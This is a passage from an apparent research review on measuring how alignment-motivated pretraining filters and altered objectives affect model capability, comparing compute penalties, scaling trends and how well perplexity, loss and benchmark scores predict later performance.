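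The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably an extrapolation. If the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the 61-million-parameter baseline used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to far less compute than even that baseline used, so its exact value depends on how the researchers extended the line. The 30-fold slowdown is well within the measured range. The large difference between the two methods is therefore much better established than the figure of 7,000.

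Both slowdowns grew with model size because the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly as compute increased. If an ordinary model's loss is proportional to $C^{-\beta}$ and a filtered model's to $C^{-\gamma}$, the filtered model's equivalent compute is proportional to $C^{\gamma/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.03$, for example, multiplying compute by 100 multiplies the equivalent compute by only about 16, so the slowdown becomes about six times larger.

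Any harm to capability would appear in the subjects the filters were meant to keep, such as biology. Token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did, though stricter token filters further raised the loss on non-medical text. The researchers still found that larger models came closer to the best combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. They suggest that large models can learn what they need from the remaining text.

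The researchers trained the largest models on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions before giving them multiple-choice tests. This training raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. The filtered models then scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The researchers saw no noticeable decline overall on the parts of MMLU that cover subjects kept in the training data. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score but had no effect on scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

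A second version of the test skipped the extra training and compared the models' losses on the answers. The filtered models again generally matched the baseline on the subjects that the filter kept. They did very slightly worse on written answers to everyday requests, but that comparison used a single random seed.

Biology is thus the only kept subject in which the tests and the loss both indicate some damage, and the drop in test score was small. Test scores can also fail to reflect large differences between models that score near chance. On MedMCQA, one of the medical exams, document filtering and token filtering both left models near chance, although the models' equivalent compute on medical text differed more than 200-fold.

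### A compute penalty on kept text

Shilov and colleagues measure capability cost directly by applying the conversion to text they wanted their model to handle. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

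Their own method, selective gradient masking, keeps the biology articles in the training data but reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Biology articles update only these parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training.

The scaling curves come from four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each kind of test text has its own fitted power law. The table shows the compute penalty, meaning how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the altered model's loss.

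| Method | General knowledge | Subjects close to biology | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| Gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

The middle column has the largest unwanted losses. A 67% penalty means the strictly filtered model does as well on medicine, chemistry and the environment as an ordinary model trained with a third of the compute. Because training tokens grew with model size in these baselines, that ordinary model would have about 146 million parameters. Judged only on general knowledge, the strict filter would appear to have improved the model.

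The negative penalties arise because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more general text in place of the removed articles. This explanation seems incomplete for the weak filter, because replacing 3.7% of the tokens gives the model less than 4% more of everything else, which should help less than 10% more compute would. Filtering may also have freed some of the network's capacity for other subjects, or the difference may be partly noise.

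Small penalties are hard to measure because the loss curve is so flat. With the review's compute exponent of 0.050, a 5% penalty raises the loss by only 0.26%, or about 0.008 nats at a loss of 3. Shilov and colleagues average each loss over three runs, which reduces noise, but the fitted curve is still uncertain. They report the penalty for gradient masking on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in others.

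Before measuring loss on removed text, they also train a small correction to the model's overall preference for each token. Without it, setting parameters to zero could make biology terms so improbable that the loss would look much worse than the missing knowledge justifies. The 99% penalty on biology is still approximate, because it corresponds to an ordinary model smaller than any of the four baselines.

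### Whether the cost shrinks or grows with scale

Whether the harm from filtering appears to shrink with scale can depend on the unit. Suppose a filter always raises loss as much as a 10% cut in training compute would. If loss scales as compute to the power −0.050, the loss gap is about 0.016 nats when the baseline's loss is 3, and 0.011 nats when a larger baseline's loss is 2. The gap in nats shrinks by a third, although the equivalent cut in compute is 10% at both sizes. A shrinking loss gap is therefore weak evidence that filtering harms larger models less.

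Most evidence on scale comes from filters that select for quality, and it suggests that strict filtering becomes less worthwhile as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and reports that the best share to keep is the top 3% for a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and the top 30% for one of $10^{23}$. The largest training runs used to fit its scaling curves had about $10^{22}$ operations, so the 30% figure is probably a projection.

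The study compares the compute needed to reach the same benchmark scores, instead of the same loss on a fixed text. It predicts a model's loss on the benchmark answers from its size and training tokens, then predicts accuracy from that loss. On average, a model trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much compute to match one trained on the selected text. For one of the two web collections, this multiple ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy. Equivalent compute depends on the choice of benchmark as much as on the choice of test text.

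In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied what happens when a developer has plenty of compute but limited text. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on each version, often for many passes.

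The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long they trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, and this happened sooner in larger models. The result is more convincing because all three test collections consisted of cleaned, educational or synthetic text, which should have favoured the models trained on filtered text.

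The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from poor text without disturbing what it learns from good text, while a small model has to split its capacity between them. They improved a 330-million-parameter model by adding web pages with shuffled words to its training data. The model lost this advantage on the first token of a document, where it can't yet tell whether the words are in order, but this hardly affected its average loss.

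The more text is available, the more training a model needs before unfiltered text beats filtered text. With a sample of 670 million tokens, a billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the sample before unfiltered text beat text filtered with RefinedWeb, a common set of filters that kept 13% of the tokens. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, it needed about ten passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on the filtered version at around $10^{30}$ operations. They estimate that the largest training runs use around $5 \times 10^{26}$, about 2,000 times less, and expect filtering to remain useful whenever compute is the bottleneck.

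This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that larger models cope better with strict filters, but the two experiments differ in how much text was available. Rathi and Radford gave each model the recommended number of tokens for its size, while Mohri and colleagues repeated a fixed sample many times. A large model can make up for removed text if there is enough other text. Once it has trained on the remaining text many times, the removed text becomes more valuable, even if much of it is low quality.

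Alignment filters usually remove much less than these quality filters. The review gives an exponent of 0.095 for the amount of training data, so losing a tenth of the distinct text would raise the loss by about 1%, or 0.024 nats at a loss of 2.4. The compute exponent converts that gap to a compute penalty of about 18%. This rough estimate applies to a developer who has run out of fresh text and assumes that the removed text was as useful as the rest.

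## Which measures agreed with later performance

Developers usually measure capability cost early, on a small model or before post-training, and hope the result will hold for the finished model. An early measure should therefore rank models in the order of their later performance. The 2023 experiments applied several measures to the same models, so they at least show whether the measures agreed with one another.

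### Rankings in the 2023 experiments

The table ranks the five altered objectives that Korbak and colleagues tested, with 1 for the smallest loss of capability. The HumanEval ranks are for pass@100. Objectives that the study's text does not put in order share a range of ranks.

| Objective | Toxicity: KL | Toxicity: GLUE | Toxicity: LAMBADA | Personal information: KL | Personal information: GLUE | Personal information: LAMBADA | Code: KL | Code: HumanEval |
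|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–4 | 3 | 1 | 1–4 | 4 |
| Filtering | 2–5 | 2 | 2–5 | 5 | 4 | 3–5 | 5 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | 2–5 | 3 | 2–5 | 1–4 | 1 | 2 | 1–4 | 5 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 2–5 | 4 | 2–5 | 1–4 | 2 | 3–5 | 1–4 | 2–3 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 2–5 | 5 | 2–5 | 1–4 | 5 | 3–5 | 1–4 | 2–3 |

The measures broadly agree on toxicity. Conditional training came first on KL, GLUE and LAMBADA, and the two reward-weighted objectives did poorly on KL and GLUE. If the measures were unrelated, all three would have the same winner only 1 time in 25.

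KL and GLUE disagreed on personal information, where advantage-weighted regression did poorly on KL but slightly beat the baseline on GLUE. On code, filtering came last on KL but first on HumanEval.

Five objectives are too few to settle which measure is right. They can be ranked in 120 ways, so agreement between two measures is significant at the 5% level only if they give the same order or differ by one swap of neighbours. Even GLUE's own orders for toxicity and personal information don't agree that closely, with a rank correlation of only 0.2.

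There was only one pretrained model per objective and task, so a lucky conditional-training run on toxicity would have done well on every measure. Agreement between measures is therefore good evidence that one model is better than another, but weaker evidence that its objective is better.

### Fifty variants of one model

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, compared many more models. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, learning rate, mix of sources, document length, and whether a label naming the source preceded each document.

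The researchers then fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning (five datasets), answering questions from retrieved documents (four) and answering questions from memory (two). For each of the 1,225 possible pairs among the fifty models, they checked whether the model with the better score on a proxy before fine-tuning also performed better afterwards. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which this was true, where guessing would give 50%.

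| Proxy before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Few-shot commonsense reasoning | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| Few-shot questions with documents | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Few-shot questions from memory | 44 | 45 | 47 |

Next-token perplexity is the ordinary kind of perplexity. The researchers measured span-corruption perplexity by hiding short stretches of text and scoring how well the model filled them in.

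The model with the lower ordinary perplexity was the worse one after fine-tuning two thirds of the time, so choosing the model with the higher perplexity would usually have been right. A classifier trained to combine all five proxies chose the better model in 73% to 75% of pairs, and it relied on ordinary perplexity more than on two of the few-shot tests.

The few-shot test closest to a task was not always the best predictor of fine-tuned performance on it. For questions answered from memory, few-shot scores on the same questions predicted fine-tuned performance slightly worse than guessing, while few-shot scores on questions with documents predicted it correctly in 70% of pairs.

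The study has a serious confound because its variants had different training objectives. Only 15 of the 50 used next-token prediction alone, and another 10 combined it with other objectives. A model trained to fill gaps is likely to do poorly on next-token perplexity simply because it was trained on a different task. One such variant had the worst perplexity of all 50 and one of the two best commonsense scores after fine-tuning.

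Excluding those variants leaves 15 plain next-token models with published scores. In the 97 pairs of these models without a tie in the rounded scores, the model with lower perplexity was better at commonsense reasoning 27 times (28%), so the different objectives don't explain the whole failure. The learning rate explains part of it. Across five variants trained on the same text, perplexity steadily worsened as the learning rate increased, while the fine-tuned score rose from 69.8 to 70.9.

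Six of the plain variants differed only in their mix of sources, which is the closest this study comes to filtering. In 5 of the 15 possible pairs of these variants, the one with lower perplexity also had the better commonsense score. The variant trained only on Common Crawl had the worst perplexity of the six but scored 71.6 on commonsense, compared with 70.9 for the standard mix. The researchers measured perplexity on the Pile, which includes code, books and scientific papers, so a model's perplexity probably depended heavily on how many of those sources it had trained on.

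Perplexity and fine-tuned score agreed on the order of 5 out of 15 pairs of models, which could easily be chance, since each variant was run once and the fine-tuned scores were all between 70.2 and 71.7. Perplexity was no help in choosing between these mixes, but six models are not enough to show that it was reliably misleading.

Another variant put a label naming the source before each document, which resembles conditional training. Its perplexity was slightly worse than that of the same model without labels, but its commonsense score was 0.9 points higher. However, none of the 50 variants was alignment-shaped, and no label marked text as good or bad.

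All the proxies were weak when two models performed similarly after fine-tuning. The best few-shot test and the classifier picked the better model about half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest difference, and about 90% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Ordinary perplexity became less accurate as the difference grew. If a change to pretraining lowers scores by a point or two, the original and altered models would probably be among the hardest pairs to rank.

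### Pruned and filtered training text

Perplexity can mislead even when every model has the same objective. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a reference model with 125 million parameters and measured its perplexity on each training document. They used these values to discard half the documents, then trained larger models on the rest. The best half to keep was the one with the highest perplexity for the Pile, but the middle half by perplexity for Dolma.

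They tested models with 1 billion parameters on held-out text from the unpruned collections and on 33 question-answering tasks. A task score of 0 is what random guessing would get, and 100 means every answer was right.

| Training text | Test perplexity | Loss gap (nats) | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, unpruned | 7.83 | | 13.73 |
| Pile, pruned | 8.51 | 0.083 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, unpruned | 13.53 | | 13.84 |
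| Dolma, pruned | 14.33 | 0.057 | 15.35 |

Pruning made the models worse at predicting ordinary text and better at the tasks. With the compute exponent of 0.050 used earlier, the loss gap on the Pile makes the pruned model equivalent to an ordinary model trained with about 45% of its compute. But the pruned model reached the baseline's task score in 1.31 times fewer steps. Equivalent compute therefore wrongly implies that pruning hurt performance on these tasks.

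Ankner and colleagues point out that a model trained on pruned text is a biased estimator of the original text, so testing it on that text is unlikely to be fair. The same applies to a model trained on filtered text and tested on unfiltered text.

The task average also hides some losses. On the Pile, pruning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's language-understanding score from 28.1 to 33.2 but slightly lowered its reading-comprehension score. In the 3-billion-parameter model, pruning lowered the symbolic-problem-solving score from 4.9 to 2.9. A developer who mainly needed symbolic reasoning would have had reason to worry about the pruned model, but perplexity on the whole collection would not have shown that this was the skill affected.

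Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, found that even loss measured only on good text can fail to agree with later performance. They studied a common kind of filter, a classifier that learns to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web text. Developers keep the web pages that it rates as most like the collection.

The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective versions of a web collection. Every version had enough text to avoid repetition. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy. But for most of the high-quality collections, loss on the collection itself fell and then rose as filtering became stricter. For two of them, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the high-quality text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

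The explanation lies in what the classifier learns. If $p_H(x)$ is the probability of a document in the high-quality collection and $p_W(x)$ its probability on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x)+p_W(x)}$$

The order of the documents depends only on the ratio $p_H(x)/p_W(x)$. Suppose general articles make up 20% of the high-quality collection and 10% of the web, while worked proofs make up 1% and 0.1%. The ratio is 2 for the articles and 10 for the proofs, so a strict filter may keep the proofs and drop the articles. The resulting model would be good at proofs but worse at general articles, which make up much more of the high-quality collection.

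To check this, the researchers divided a collection of scientific text into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most useful for ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning a larger model on it improved the score, but fine-tuning on the whole collection did not.

A later version of the study, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), adds that training on the filtered web text can work better than training on the high-quality text itself, even when there is enough high-quality text to train on.

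These results don't undermine the earlier argument that a higher loss on kept text is a sign of real damage, because the high-quality collection is not kept text. A strict filter would remove part of it. But an alignment filter built from approved examples could produce the same pattern, and a higher average loss on those examples might then mean only that the filter favours some of them over others.

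Most of the evidence for better performance comes from one benchmark, ARC-Easy. When the researchers used ARC-Easy itself as the high-quality collection, loss and accuracy improved together. Loss may therefore be a good guide to accuracy if the test text is close enough to the task.

### Models trained on the same data

Loss works much better when models differ in size, architecture or training time but share their training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For a given training collection, the two were related by

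$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

Here $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{task}}$ are the lowest losses a model could reach with that training data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect on the curve. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, hardly changed it.

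Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, though models trained on the Pile and on a deduplicated version of it fell on only slightly different curves. So two models with the same loss on general text can differ on tasks if a filter has changed their training data. The study measured the loss on correct answers, which is smoother than accuracy but ignores how much probability the model assigns to wrong answers.

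Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction more strongly in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that loss fully captures capability while the data stay fixed, but that the relation no longer holds when the data change. In their experiment, transformers with two different arrangements of normalisation layers followed the same trend of accuracy against loss.

Their results also suggest caution about tuning in small experiments. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the training settings they tried came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% with 134 million parameters. An altered objective could therefore appear to reduce capability in a very small model because the researchers tried too few settings.

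Some changes to the training data seem to preserve the relation between validation loss and task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several strategies for expanding the training data, in models of different sizes. All the runs fell on a single curve of task performance against validation loss. One possible reason is that expanding a dataset, for example by repeating its documents, can leave its mix of subjects much the same, while filtering usually changes it.

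Loss may not predict performance on every task, even when models share training data. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law relates the logarithm of accuracy directly to training compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

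Loss can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one for a purely mathematical reason. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more confident model has a lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model gives its preferred answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.60 and is right 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.632 nats. A second model gives its preferred answer 0.95 and is right 80% of the time, but its loss is higher, at 0.640 nats, because it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.05 whenever it is wrong. An alteration that changes a model's confidence can therefore improve accuracy while worsening loss, or the reverse.

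### Which text and which tasks

When training data differ, the text used to measure loss can change which corpus looks better. In the earlier of their two studies, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a collection that mixes web pages with other sources, by plotting performance on HellaSwag against loss. The two sets of models fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked much better at any given loss when it was measured on code.

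On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the text used to measure loss from C4 to code reversed which training corpus looked better. This is probably because C4 contains less code. A model trained on C4 has to be larger, or train for longer, to reach the same loss on code, and by then it is better at everyday English.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a large commercial model, compares rankings of models by loss with rankings by average benchmark score. The agreement score was only 42% when the developers measured loss on held-out training documents, but it was 87% on selected web pages, 93% on benchmark text and 94% on selected code.

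The comparison came from a search for the best batch size, so the models apparently differed more in training settings than in data. If so, the results are also evidence against the view that loss fully predicts performance when the data are fixed. The figures are high partly because the developers chose the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks. To remove this bias, they would need to repeat the comparison on models they hadn't used to choose the datasets.

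A single average loss may not be enough to predict benchmark accuracy, even on well-chosen text. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts accuracy for different mixes of training data, but needs the losses on more than 200 validation sets to do so accurately.

Benchmark scores provide the strongest evidence that small experiments can compare corpora. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora, with three random seeds. The corpora included versions of Dolma with and without Reddit, and versions of other collections with stricter or looser quality filters. In about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that gave better benchmark scores in a model with 150 million parameters also did so in a model with 1 billion.

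For very small models, the probability they gave the correct answer was often a better guide to later performance than their accuracy. A small model may get almost every programming problem wrong, but still give the correct solution a higher probability after training on a better corpus. Using probability instead of accuracy took predictions from near chance to about 80% correct on two programming benchmarks, but didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy became the better guide when models were close to the target size.

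In small models, the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, predicted which corpus was better about as well as the probability of the right answer did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how familiar the model is with the subject. So if an altered corpus raises answer probability, the model may have had more exposure to the topic without getting better at choosing between answers.

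By contrast, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that loss on generic text correlates poorly with later benchmark scores when developers use small models to choose between corpora. It also notes that benchmark accuracy can be noisy or at chance in such models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the second problem by giving a model part of the help it needs, which raises its accuracy smoothly even on a benchmark where it would otherwise score near zero. Forecasts of the largest model's accuracy based on these results had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law.

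Choosing a test is still difficult when models are fine-tuned first. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) evaluates models pretrained across several machines that do not share their data. The models' perplexities differed clearly, but their average GLUE scores after full fine-tuning all fell between 50.0 and 53.1, and the models ranked in a different order. Of the fine-tuning methods tested, training only the new output layer produced results that matched perplexity most closely.

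The paper describes fine-tuning as masking the differences between models, but the results could also mean that the differences in perplexity did not matter for GLUE. The GLUE scores are also very low. An untrained network averaged 53.4 in the 2023 study, so pretraining may have given these models little that GLUE could detect, though the two set-ups differ.

### Choosing measures for an altered corpus

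An alignment filter changes the training data, so researchers can't assume that a loss gap corresponds to the same difference in benchmark scores for a model trained on filtered data as for ordinary models. To test this, they can train ordinary models of several sizes, or save checkpoints during one run, then plot benchmark scores against loss and see where the filtered-data model falls.

Suppose ordinary models with losses of 2.5 and 2.4 nats score 50 and 54 on a benchmark, and the altered model has a loss of 2.5. If the altered model scores 50, it is on the ordinary curve, and its loss gap is a fair guide to its performance on that benchmark. The gap overstates the drop in capability if the model scores 54 and understates it if the model scores 46. Each type of task needs its own plot, because the altered model may be above the curve for science questions and below it for fiction.

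The test text should cover the abilities the designers want to keep, with a separate loss for each. For a toxicity filter, that might mean news, novels, informal conversation and text in the dialects the classifier tends to flag. Researchers can use ordinary models to find which of these losses predict performance on the relevant tasks. They should choose the losses before testing the altered model, because otherwise they may pick the text on which that model happens to look best.

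Comparing models takes more care when the training objective has changed than when only the data has. A model trained with unlikelihood or control tokens was trained on a different task from the baseline, like the gap-filling models in Zeng and colleagues' study. Its next-token loss, even on well-chosen text, may be a poor guide to later performance. Answer probabilities can also mislead, because the new objective may have changed the model's confidence, so accuracy is safer once the model is well above chance.

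Comparing the two models after the same post-training is still the most direct check. If that takes too much compute for every candidate, less compute-intensive measures can narrow the list. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a shortlist of seven or eight models chosen by the combined classifier always included the best one. But the classifier was trained on other variants that had already been fine-tuned, and no comparable set of alignment-shaped models exists.
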